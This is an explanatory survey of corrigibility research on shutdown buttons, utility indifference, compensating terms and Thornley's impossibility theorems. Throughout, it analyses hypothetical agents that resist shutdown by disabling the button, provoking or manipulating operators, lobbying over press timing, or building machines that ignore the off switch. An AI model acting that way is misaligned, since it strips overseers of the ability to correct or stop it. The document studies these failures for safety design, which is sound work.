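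Armstrong found a way round this version too. The robot programs its helper so that a helper finished on schedule holds the robot back for one turn before pursuing the task, while a helper finished a turn late starts on the task immediately. At every stage of the work, carrying on and pausing lead to the same expected reward, so the robot incurs no penalty for carrying on. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can escape any penalty on its abilities if it can restrict its own future actions as it likes. The agent may not even need a helper. For example, a robot that jams its steering so that it can't turn towards the red button can walk past the button without becoming more able to reach it.

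The repair also gives up protection of the vase, which the original penalty did well. If the robot's task reward doesn't depend on the vase, breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's ability to do its task, and the repaired penalty ignores such reductions anyway. This version addresses the danger of an agent that accumulates power, but designers who want to protect vases would still need a second penalty.

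Both the penalty and the objection depend on the agent actually maximising the formula. Turner has since come to think it is a mistake to assume that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. If he is right, an agent trained with this penalty might never look for the loophole, but designers couldn't count on it to keep respecting the penalty in new situations.

Overman and Bayati's overseers could at least recognise a proposal to build a helper and score it accordingly, even if the helper changed none of the agent's abilities. If they missed it, the guarantee would no longer apply, because it assumes that the default action is harmless. Once a harmful helper is running, the damage continues even if the agent does nothing, so raising λ no longer helps.

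## Making an agent indifferent to a shutdown button

In the gridworld tests, an impact penalty kept the agent from interfering with the off switch in some versions but not in others. Utility indifference directly changes the utility the agent receives if someone uses the switch.

### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong set out the idea in 2010 for his example of an AI with a guard and a detonator. He puts a random event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, between the guard's button and the explosives. With probability $p$, very close to one, $X$ is 1 and the explosives go off. Otherwise $X$ is 0 and the detonator fails.

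Let $u$ be the AI's original utility function. The designers sort all the worlds in which the measurement takes place into groups, and two worlds belong to the same group if they have exactly the same history up to that moment. Each group $E$ then splits into $E_1$, where $X$ is 1, and $E_0$, where $X$ is 0. The new utility function $v$ is the same as $u$ except for worlds $\omega$ in $E_1$, where

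$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - \mathbb{E}[u \mid E_1] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid E_0]$$

Suppose the AI has just taken over a factory when the guard presses the button. If the detonator fails, the AI expects a utility of 80. If the explosives go off, it expects 5, because a few machines will carry on without it. The correction adds 75 to every world in $E_1$, so those worlds keep their order. For example, a world in which the leftover machines do unusually well goes from 9 to 84.

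The proof that the expectations are now equal takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid E_1] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid E_1] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid E_1] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid E_0] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid E_0]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid E_0] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid E_0]$$

The first line holds because both correction terms are constant within a group, and the second because $v$ equals $u$ on $E_0$. For the whole group, the AI expects $p$ times this amount plus $1-p$ times the same amount, so $p$ drops out. What the AI learns before the measurement doesn't change this, because the two halves of a group have identical histories and an observation can therefore only rule out whole groups. Armstrong concludes that the AI makes the same decisions before the measurement whatever $p$ is. If it decides to defect, it has no reason to take over the detonator first.

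Designers need to match worlds by their history because a single correction for all explosions fails. A reader gave an example in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's blog post on the same idea. The AI assigns a utility of 2 to survival, 2 to an explosion if a backup of its code exists, and 0 to an explosion if there is no backup. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup exists, so an explosion is worth 1 on average. A single correction would add 1 to every world with an explosion, and the AI would then expect 2 either way. But if it found out that it had no backup, survival would be worth 2 and an explosion only 1, so it would have a reason to disarm the explosives. If designers match worlds by history, they add 0 to explosions with a backup and 2 to those without one, and the AI stays indifferent whatever it finds out.

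An AI can't distinguish all these histories at the start. Armstrong shows that it can begin with a single correction for several groups of histories and refine that correction later without changing the value of the combined group. If designers had a rough version of the utility function that people could understand, they could also use this result to check that the average utility after a 1 equals the average after a 0 for any set of histories they can pick out.

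Another reader suggested that an indifferent AI could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be blown up if it lost. The AI would then survive only if it won, so the correction might credit it with a win in every case. Armstrong replied that by the time of the measurement the ticket has already lost, both in the world where the explosives go off and in the one where they fail. The blown-up AI therefore gets the value of a losing ticket. (The 2015 construction below makes a coarser comparison, and the trick works on it.)

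### Why a quantum event

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss partly because its probability $p$ stays fixed. The result about combining groups requires the same $p$ for every history, and if $p$ only expressed the AI's ignorance, it would change as the AI learned more.

The other reason is the risk of dividing by zero, which Armstrong and Levinstein later avoided with their noisy start signal. If the AI works out in advance that $X$ is certain to be 1, every world in $E_0$ has probability zero and $\mathbb{E}[u \mid E_0]$ is undefined. The AI then has to correct the value of possible worlds using the value of impossible ones, and what it does next depends on the details of its code. Armstrong would accept a coin toss in a chaotic environment, which is hard to predict even if it isn't random in the quantum sense.

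The correction may also persist if the AI rewrites itself. Applying it a second time changes nothing, since the two expectations are already equal. Armstrong expects that an AI with such a utility function would usually replace it with another that has the same property, but he doesn't consider this guaranteed. The AI could, for instance, raise the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place, which the correction doesn't affect.

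The benefit to the guard is debatable. One reader pointed out that the AI would ignore the explosives but still account for everything else the guard could do, such as phoning the power plant, so it would keep seeming cooperative until it could survive all of that. Armstrong agreed that the explosives might make little difference here, except perhaps to gain some time while the AI dealt with the other countermeasures. He thought the method had better uses than his own example.

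### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

Explosives work whether or not the AI cooperates, but if a shutdown button relies on the agent to shut itself down, the agent needs a utility function that makes shutting down worthwhile. Soares and colleagues therefore combine the normal utility $U_N$ with the shutdown utility $U_S$. In their model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, observes $o$, which includes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action $a_2$. The probability of each observation depends on $a_1$, so the agent can influence whether anyone presses the button.

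For each first action $a_1$ and observation $o$, the agent finds the second action $a_2$ that maximises its combined utility $U(a_1, o, a_2)$. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, given that it will follow with those second actions.

In the simplest design, $U_S$ is a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down and something lower for doing anything else. The agent gets $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Once somebody presses it, the agent will shut down whatever $c$ is, because any other action gives it less. If the agent had only $U_S$, the designers could add a million to it without changing any decision. In the combined utility function, however, $c$ matters because the agent compares it with what it could get from $U_N$.

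Write $q(a_1)$ for the chance of a press after the first action, and $v_N(a_1)$ for the $U_N$ the agent gets if there is no press and it then acts as well as it can. The value of a first action is

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = (1 - q(a_1))\,v_N(a_1) + q(a_1)\,c$$

Suppose leaving the button alone gives a $U_N$ of 10 and a 50% chance of a press. Disabling the button takes some effort, so it gives a $U_N$ of only 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 10%. With $c = 1$, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and disabling it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the agent disables the button.

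Theorem 1 generalises this. Let $a^*$ be the default action, with value $v^*$ and press probability $q^*$, and let $a^-$ be an action that lowers both, to $v^-$ and $q^-$. The agent gains from $a^-$ if the following difference is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a^-] - \mathbb{E}[U; a^*] = (1-q^-)\,v^- - (1-q^*)\,v^* - (q^* - q^-)\,c$$

The reward $c$ appears only in the last term, and $q^* - q^-$ is positive, so the difference grows as $c$ falls. When $c$ is below some threshold, the difference is positive and the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press. In the example, the difference is 3.1 − 0.4$c$, so the threshold is 7.75.

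Raising $c$ creates the opposite problem, as Theorem 2 shows. Suppose the agent can also provoke the operator, which reduces $U_N$ to 9 and raises the chance of a press to 90%. Provoking the operator is worth 0.4$c$ − 4.1 more than leaving the button alone, so the agent prefers it when $c$ is above 10.25. With $c = 12$, leaving the button alone is worth 11 and provoking the operator is worth 11.7. The proof mirrors the previous one, since $c$ now has a positive coefficient.

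A fixed reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would work here, but the safe range shrinks when the agent loses less utility by manipulating the button or the operator. If disabling the button and provoking the operator each reduced utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would run only from 9.775 to 10.025. Soares and colleagues note that designers could set the reward $c$ to the highest $U_N$ available without a press, which is 10 here. Even then, an action that made a press 99% likely and reduced $U_N$ to 9 would be worth 9.99, so the agent would lose only 0.01 by taking it.

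Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent in charge of a car factory to show how exactly the rewards before and after a button press must balance. The agent earns 2 for every petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it does better to build electric cars. It can also give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was below 2 and for an earlier press when it was above 2. It stopped lobbying only at exactly 2, where a press did not change its earnings.

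Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the same dilemma in an environment like Leike and colleagues' gridworld with the interruption button. An agent penalised for refusing shutdown requests does best by making the detour to the button, while one rewarded for accepting them does best by going back to trigger a request.

Designers would have to find the right $c$ before starting the agent, without knowing how much $U_N$ it will be able to get. Even a correct value can become wrong when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery, can suddenly get much more $U_N$, and so has a reason to prevent its shutdown. An agent that suffers a loss has a reason to get itself shut down. Holtman adds that if people choose the reward when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about that choice.

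### The compensating term

Designers don't have to find the balance in advance if the agent can calculate it. Holtman credits this insight to Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, and Soares and colleagues use a variation of the same technique. They define

$$U(a_1,o,a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{without a press} \\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{after a press} \end{cases}$$

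where the compensating term is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The first part gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The second part subtracts what it expects from $U_S$, so it gains nothing by causing one. Here $U_S$ can depend on the first action, for example on whether the agent has built a machine that nobody can switch off, and no longer has to be a fixed reward.

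Armstrong's 2010 correction has the same form, but there are two differences. His AI has the same utility function $u$ in both branches, while this agent changes from $U_N$ to $U_S$. He also matches worlds that share their entire history up to the random event, whereas $f$ depends only on the agent's first action. (With more than three steps, $f$ needs a separate value for every partial history.)

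The definition looks circular. To calculate $f$, the agent has to know what it will expect after a press, which depends on its second action. But it chooses its second action to maximise $U$, and $U$ contains $f$. The circle breaks because $f$ doesn't depend on the second action. By the time the agent chooses $a_2$, it has already taken $a_1$, so $f(a_1)$ is a fixed number that adds the same amount to every option:

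$$\arg\max_{a_2}\big[U_S(a_1,o,a_2) + f(a_1)\big] = \arg\max_{a_2} U_S(a_1,o,a_2)$$

The agent can therefore use $U_S$ alone to work out its best response to a press, and $U_N$ alone to work out its best response to no press. It then calculates both expectations and subtracts one from the other to get $f$. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write the construction as an algorithm in which the agent finds the best later behaviour for each possible first step, calculates the compensation, and only then chooses the first step.

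Theorem 3 follows from the same equation. It states that after the button is pressed, the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent with the utility function $U_S$ would. The agent therefore shuts down if $U_S$ rewards shutting down.

The table applies the compensating term to the earlier example, with $U_S$ at 1 after any press.

| First action | $U_N$ without a press | Chance of a press | Value without compensation | $f$ | Value with compensation |
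| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 50% | 5.5 | 9 | 10 |
| Disable it | 9 | 10% | 8.2 | 8 | 9 |
| Provoke the operator | 9 | 90% | 1.8 | 8 | 9 |

With compensation, the agent gets 10 without a press and 1 + 9 = 10 after a press if it leaves the button alone. If it disables the button, it gets 9 without a press and 1 + 8 = 9 after a press. So it leaves the button alone. If $U_S$ were 12 instead of 1, the compensation $f$ would be −2 for leaving the button alone and −3 for the other two actions, and the last column would stay the same.

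### What the agent will pay to change the odds

For Theorem 4, let $v_N(a_1)$ now stand for $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, since the observation may include other things besides the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent always prefers the first action with the higher $v_N$. Without a press, $U$ is the same as $U_N$, so the agent expects $v_N(a_1)$. After a press it expects

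$$\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + f(a_1) = v_N(a_1)$$

because the second part of $f$ cancels the expected $U_S$. Both branches give the same amount, so the value of the action is

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = (1-q)\,v_N(a_1) + q\,v_N(a_1) = v_N(a_1)$$

whatever the chance $q$ of a press. If disabling the button lowers $v_N$ by even a millionth of a point, the agent won't do it, however likely a press is. The designers don't have to know the price of manipulation, as they did with a fixed reward.

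Designers do have to make sure that the agent loses something by disabling the button. If it lost nothing, it would be indifferent between disabling the button and leaving it alone, and might do either. If the agent had another use for the button's wiring, it would take the wiring. Holtman saw this in his factory with a many-step version of the compensating term. When pressing or disabling the button reduced production by 1%, the agent left the button alone, and when it increased production by 1%, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it. He suggests building the button so that interfering with it uses up substantial resources.

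The proof also assumes that $f$ exists. If the agent's first action makes a press certain, the expectation of $U_N$ without a press is zero divided by zero, as in Armstrong's construction. This is a practical problem for an agent that predicts well. Holtman's simulated agent routinely knew one step ahead that people were going to press the button, so the 2015 term was undefined just when the agent needed it. When he had the simulator replace the undefined value with zero, the agent went back to lobbying for a later press, and he argues that no other constant would have restored the balance. Carey and Everitt avoid the problem by assuming that every instruction has a nonzero probability whatever the agent does. Designers could try to meet this assumption with a device that occasionally garbles the button's signal, provided the agent can't remove the device.

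### Planning as if nobody will press

Suppose another agent has only the utility function $U_N$ and is certain that nobody will press the button. It ranks its first actions by $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, which is $v_N(a_1)$. By Theorem 4, the compensated agent ranks them the same way, so the two agents choose the same first action. If nobody then presses the button, the compensated agent's utility is $U_N$, so the two agents also choose the same second action, which gives Theorem 5.

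*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the result with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the casino adjusts the money in the blue box to match the red one. A player who puts $60 in the red box gets $60 however the coin lands, so the best choice is to put all $100 there. The player acts as if the coin were certain to select the red box, while knowing that it is fair.

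In the same way, the compensated agent can accurately estimate the chance that someone will press the button and still plan as if that chance were zero. If it knows there is a 50% chance that someone will stop it tonight, it will still start a job whose benefits come only next week.

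## What indifference does not secure

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in an agent that plans as if nobody will press its shutdown button. The agent has no incentive to make sure that the machines it builds will stop on command, and when events go badly for it, it may have a reason to press its own button.

### Machines that ignore the button

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It can include code that safely halts the machinery when someone presses the button, or leave that code out and save a little time, worth an illustrative 0.01 in $U_N$. The designers have tried to prevent this omission by making $U_S$ subtract 1,000 points, also an illustrative figure, if the machinery keeps running after a press. Let $v_S$ be the $U_S$ that the agent expects after a press, just as $v_N$ is the $U_N$ it expects without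 one.

| Machinery | $v_N$ | $v_S$ | Compensation $f = v_N - v_S$ | Value after a press, $v_S + f$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops on command | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps running | 100.01 | −1,000 | 1,100.01 | 100.01 |

The compensation makes up for whatever the agent expects to lose in a shutdown, so if a shutdown is 1,000 points worse, the compensation is 1,000 points higher. The agent gets 100.01 points if it leaves the code out, whether or not someone presses the button, and 100 if it includes the code. It therefore leaves the code out, even if it is 99% sure that someone will press the button.

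This is an instance of Theorem 6. If one action has a higher $v_N$ by ε and another has a higher $v_S$ by δ, the agent chooses the action with the higher $v_N$, however small ε and however large δ. This follows directly from Theorem 4, since the value of a first action is its $v_N$.

Without the compensating term, the agent would be more careful. If the chance of a button press were 1%, it would expect a utility of 99 from obedient machinery and about 89 from disobedient machinery. The compensation removes the agent's reason to prepare for shutdown along with its reason to resist it. The same applies when the agent starts new processes or rewrites its own code, so the construction fails the fourth requirement completely.

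Soares and colleagues think this fault will be hard to fix, because compensating the agent for its losses in a shutdown is central to the method. They also see a conflict between their requirements, since an agent that acts exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser until someone presses the button has to take the extra 0.01. Designers could relax the fifth requirement and let the agent give up some utility to keep its machines obedient, but they would have to decide how much. If it had to put obedience above everything else, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

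Designers could instead subtract points from $U_N$ for every machine that ignores the button. They would then have to define which machines count, the difficulty Armstrong raised with his example of the rolling boulder.

### An arm that presses the button

In the other example, the agent watches a coin toss. It gets a $U_N$ of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Before the toss, it can build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent values each option by the $U_N$ it expects given no press:

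$$\mathbb{E}[U;\text{watch}] = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

$$\mathbb{E}[U;\text{arm}] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10$$

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent shuts down and receives 10 in compensation. The coin still lands heads half the time, but the agent would build the arm even if doing so reduced $U_N$ by 4.

Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed $U_N$ of 9 and a one-in-a-million chance of 10, with an arm that presses the shutdown button if the gamble fails. The agent values the gamble at 10 and takes it, although it will almost certainly shut down as a result.

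This is consistent with Theorem 4, because the agent still won't accept a lower $v_N$ to change the chance of a press. The arm raises $v_N$ by changing which worlds are left without a press.

The agent also has a reason to remove an arm that presses the button on heads. If it leaves the arm alone, no press means the coin landed tails, so it expects 0, whereas without the arm it expects 5. Soares and colleagues point out that if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, the agent likewise has a reason to change that tendency. An agent that can't reach its button might also commit to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people will press the button for it.

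This behaviour has been compared with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Here, an agent manages the news if it chooses an action because it makes good news likely given that nobody presses the button, even though the action does not make the good outcome more likely.

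The arm exploits the fact that this formula calculates compensation from the first action alone. With Armstrong's 2010 correction and his random event between the button and the shutdown, the agent would get only the value of tails after a press, just as his AI got only the value of a losing lottery ticket, so the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching. But matching histories doesn't solve the machinery problem, because the agent still receives compensation for the damage its machines do after a press.

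### Forcing the button in imagination

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, and left the details to later work. Carey and Everitt describe a method of this kind, which they call causal indifference and credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})]$$

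The "do" means the agent imagines someone setting the button by force, without changing anything that happened earlier. In the coin example, it imagines the button stays up even if the arm pushes it. The coin is then equally likely to have landed either way, so the first term is 5 with or without the arm. For the machinery, the sum is 100 + 0 = 100 if the machines stop on command and 100.01 − 1,000 = −899.99 if they don't. The agent therefore gains nothing from the arm, and it builds machines that stop on command.

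However, the method creates new problems. In *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), Taylor considers people who try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and use bombs instead. This would rarely happen, but an agent prepares for such cases if it imagines the button staying up regardless of what people want. Designers could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic.

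The post attributes the problem to the agent ignoring most situations that could actually arise, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. Designers could simulate the forced button with a rare physical event instead of imagining it, but the agent would still be planning for unusual cases. Taylor was unsure whether any form of indifference avoids this.

### A detour that pays

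Compensation also fails if avoiding the button is rewarding in itself. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) sets up a game in which an AI tries to learn what a person wants through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The AI has a 10% chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error leads it to value at 54 an outcome that is worth −50 to the person. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points. The person can never gain more than 2 points in a game, so the average result is a loss.

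A shutdown button helps if the designers have hard-wired the AI to obey it and the AI has to pass the button before reaching the bad outcome. The person can then recommend a safe action worth 1 point and order a shutdown if the AI goes the other way. This strategy earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points.

Carey then adds a path around the button. To make the AI indifferent, the designers give it as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on, but they calculate this reward only once it has reached the button. The faulty AI still goes past the button if the detour gives it slightly less reward than the direct path, and the person can still earn 0.9. But if the detour gives slightly more, the faulty AI avoids the button, and no strategy gives the person a positive expected result. A small gain from the detour seems as realistic as a small loss, because the AI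 might find another use for the button's materials or computing power.

The compensating term of Soares and colleagues would not prevent this detour. The term applies from the agent's first action onwards, but the agent still chooses the path with the higher $v_N$, so it would take the detour for even a small gain. Causal indifference should do better if $U_S$ heavily penalises failing to shut down, because the agent would count that penalty against any path on which pressing the shutdown button has no effect.

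Carey also considers setting the reward for shutdown equal to what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown. The AI would then be indifferent between the two, which often leaves its choice undefined. Designers could tell it to defer to the person whenever two options tie. But it would then have to defer whenever its action could affect the chance of a shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

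### When indifference does lead to obedience

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with the compensating term will obey under certain assumptions. A person is vigilant, in their terms, if they request a shutdown whenever the information they have implies that letting the agent continue would be worse on average than stopping it. They may also request one when it isn't necessary. An agent is cautious if shutting it down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level. Proposition 16 has four conditions:

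1. Whenever the agent's first decision maximises the $U_N$ it expects given no shutdown request, the person remains vigilant.
2. After any such first decision, the agent can still obey every request it might receive, which includes shutting down its subagents.
3. A request and the absence of a request both have a nonzero probability, whatever the agent does.
4. Every policy open to the agent is cautious.

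If these conditions hold, designers can set $U_S$ to −$k$ when the agent fails to shut down and 0 otherwise. If $k$ is large enough, the agent keeps the person vigilant, remains cautious and obeys every request that has some chance of occurring.

The proof starts from the earlier result that the agent's first decision maximises the $U_N$ it expects without a request. Given that decision, the person stays vigilant and the agent is still able to obey. The proof then chooses a $k$ large enough that the agent would lose more by disobeying than it could gain. Suppose the agent's expected $U_N$ always lies between −10 and 10, and every disobedient policy ignores a request at least 1% of the time. With $k$ = 2,001, a disobedient policy is worth at most 10 − 0.01 × 2,001 = −10.01. An obedient one is worth at least −10, so the agent obeys.

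The second condition excludes the construction machinery by assumption. An agent that has built machines nobody can stop has no way to obey afterwards, however large $k$ is. Causal indifference requires neither this condition nor the one about nonzero probabilities. In Proposition 17, Carey and Everitt assume only that some obedient policy exists at the start, and a large $k$ then gives the agent a reason to preserve its ability to obey.

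Both propositions assume that the agent's pursuit of its goal leaves the person vigilant. In a case that defeats both methods, the person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. The agent can increase its normal reward by first manipulating the person, who may then fail to request a shutdown they want and lose 4 points as a result. Although the agent obeys every request it receives, the person's average result is −1/4, which is worse than the 0 they would get by shutting the agent down immediately.

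Designers can check the vigilance condition only if they know what the person truly values, because Carey and Everitt define vigilance in those terms. But designers use a shutdown button because they don't trust their description of those values. The proposition also seems to allow an agent to manage the news by provoking a shutdown request whenever its luck is bad. A vigilant person may request unnecessary shutdowns, so such an agent would satisfy the conclusion, provided that it is cautious.

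### Indifference and sensible bets

The arm and the machinery show faults in one formula, so designers might hope to find a better one. A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that every formula has to give something up. It starts from two conditions that seem reasonable for an agent with utility function $U$ that should be indifferent to some event:

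- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected $U$.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected $U$ than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

An agent that breaks the second condition is willing to do worse in both cases to change the chance of the event. Designers want to rule out this kind of manipulation.

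In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to which of them wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges an extra 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He is also an eloquent pacifist who will probably persuade that country's king to surrender.

| Courier's destination and bet | $U$ if Northland wins | $U$ if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected $U$ |
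| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland, bet on Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, a sane bettor backs Southland. But weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that the courier take this bet to Southland, because that pays 0.1 more whoever wins. Once the courier is going to Southland, a sane bettor backs Northland, and weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer that the courier take that bet to Northland. The agent therefore prefers each option to the one before and ends up back at the first. The post extends the argument to every utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes, so any agent without circular preferences must sometimes break one of the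 conditions.

One commenter translated the story into a shutdown problem. A victory for Northland means no shutdown, and sending the courier there means behaving in a way that looks dangerous, so people probably press the button. A bet on Northland is a long project that can't be interrupted without a large loss, and a bet on Southland is work that people can stop at any time. The compensated agent considers only the column for no shutdown and chooses the bet with a payoff of 1.0. It therefore starts a long project while looking dangerous, for an expected $U$ of 0.1, when interruptible work would have given it 0.8. The agent satisfies weak indifference but makes bad bets, including bets at terrible odds that it won't be shut down.

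Causal indifference also leads to this result. If the agent gives equal weight to both outcomes and uses the same $U$ for each, it values the two bets sent to Northland at 0.5 and 0.4, so it too prefers the bet with an expected $U$ of 0.1 to the one with 0.8.

The same commenter would reject the condition about bets. Suppose an AI is asked to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes people love the AI too much ever to shut it down. Both plans make the chance of a shutdown almost zero, and the virus yields more $U_N$, so the condition favours the virus. This is a good objection to the condition as stated, because two plans can make a press equally unlikely when only one of them does so by interfering with people. But the proof needs the condition only for pairs of actions with the same courier going to the same country,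 which influence the war in exactly the same way. Designers who reject the condition therefore have to accept some bad bets even where no manipulation is involved.

Another commenter suggested giving up indifference and building an agent that wants to shut down whenever its users want it to. Someone replied that such an agent might try to influence what its users want, for example by making them believe it is more helpful than it is. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* itself recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways.

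### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves more general results that don't assume the agent maximises expected utility. The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the chance of a press, and the agent loses nothing by choosing one over another. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one.

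This matters because the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents often have such a preference. If an agent is indifferent between two prospects and prefers a third to one of them, it must also prefer the third to the other. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run that ends in shutdown or a longer run. Between runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 to the short run with 3. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

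In practice, interfering with a button usually takes time and energy. The Third Theorem takes account of these costs. Let $(i,j)$ be a run with utility $i$ at an earlier step and $j$ at a later one. A patient agent will give up some amount $e$ now for a large enough gain later, and will refuse an extra $e$ now if it would lose too much later:

$$(i-e,\; j+ke) \succ (i,j) \succ (i+e,\; j-le)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $k$ and $l$ set the size of the later gain and loss. A second run has the same start as $(i,j)$ but ends in shutdown. If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutting down, it prefers $(i-e, j+ke)$ to the shutdown run, so it would give up $e$ to avoid the press. If it likes shutting down at least as much as continuing, it prefers the shutdown run to $(i+e, j-le)$, so it would give up $e$ to get the press. At least one of these cases must hold.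 A more patient agent has a smaller $k$ and $l$, so it will give up more now for the same difference later.

A reasonably useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If it is also indifferent between a day without discoveries and a day switched off, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding 101 tomorrow. Designers therefore face a trade-off between patience and safety, because almost any useful task requires a patient agent.

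To be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button, designers have to be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. For each condition, Thornley asks whether a useful agent could violate it and whether that would help. The table covers the main conditions.

| Condition | Theorems | An agent that breaks it | Thornley's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It plans at least one step ahead | First | ignores what it will do next | Hard to see how it could be useful |
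| It prefers better chances of what it prefers | First | may choose worse odds for no reason | Not even minimally sensible |
| Its preferences are transitive | All | may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C | Possible, but no clear benefit |
| It doesn't mind manipulating the button | First | dislikes manipulation for its own sake | At most part of a solution |
| Other available options don't affect its preference between two prospects | All | may change its ranking when a third option appears | Some promise, but known failures |
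| It can compare any two prospects | Second, Third | has gaps where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent | Under investigation |
| It is patient | Third | gives little weight to later results | Promising, but costs usefulness |

Utility indifference violates the condition about other available options. The utility the agent gets for shutting down depends on what it could have achieved otherwise, so changing its options can change how it ranks shutting down against carrying on. The theorems therefore don't apply to utility indifference, but Thornley points to the faults that Soares and colleagues found in such agents. His later work rejects the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects.

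Designers could instead train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. Training might teach an agent not to block the button without teaching it not to build a decoy button, threaten its operators or get another agent to do the blocking. Even a general dislike could be too weak if the agent later found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. A patient agent will give up a lot to avoid a shutdown, so it may manipulate the button despite disliking it.

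Designers could make the agent less patient by giving it smaller rewards for later results. But even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give up reward to manipulate the button, and an agent with no patience would be of little use. So designers who choose this approach have to make sure that every method of manipulation, including those they haven't thought of, would require the agent to give up more reward than it is willing to.

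## Changing an agent's reward while it runs

A shutdown button replaces an agent's goal once, with a goal the designers wrote in advance. Designers might also want to correct the goal as they discover mistakes in it, or have the agent ask people what its goal should be. But the agent still has its old goal until the change comes, so it may try to influence the change to suit that goal.

Armstrong described this problem in 2015 with an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, a choice he took from an Eddie Izzard sketch. The agent gives each goal a 50% chance of being correct. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which goal is correct before it acts. Suppose it judges every outcome by the values it has now, split evenly between the two goals. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it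 asks, it will either bake a cake, which scores 0.5, or cause three deaths, which score 1.5. Asking therefore scores 1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask.

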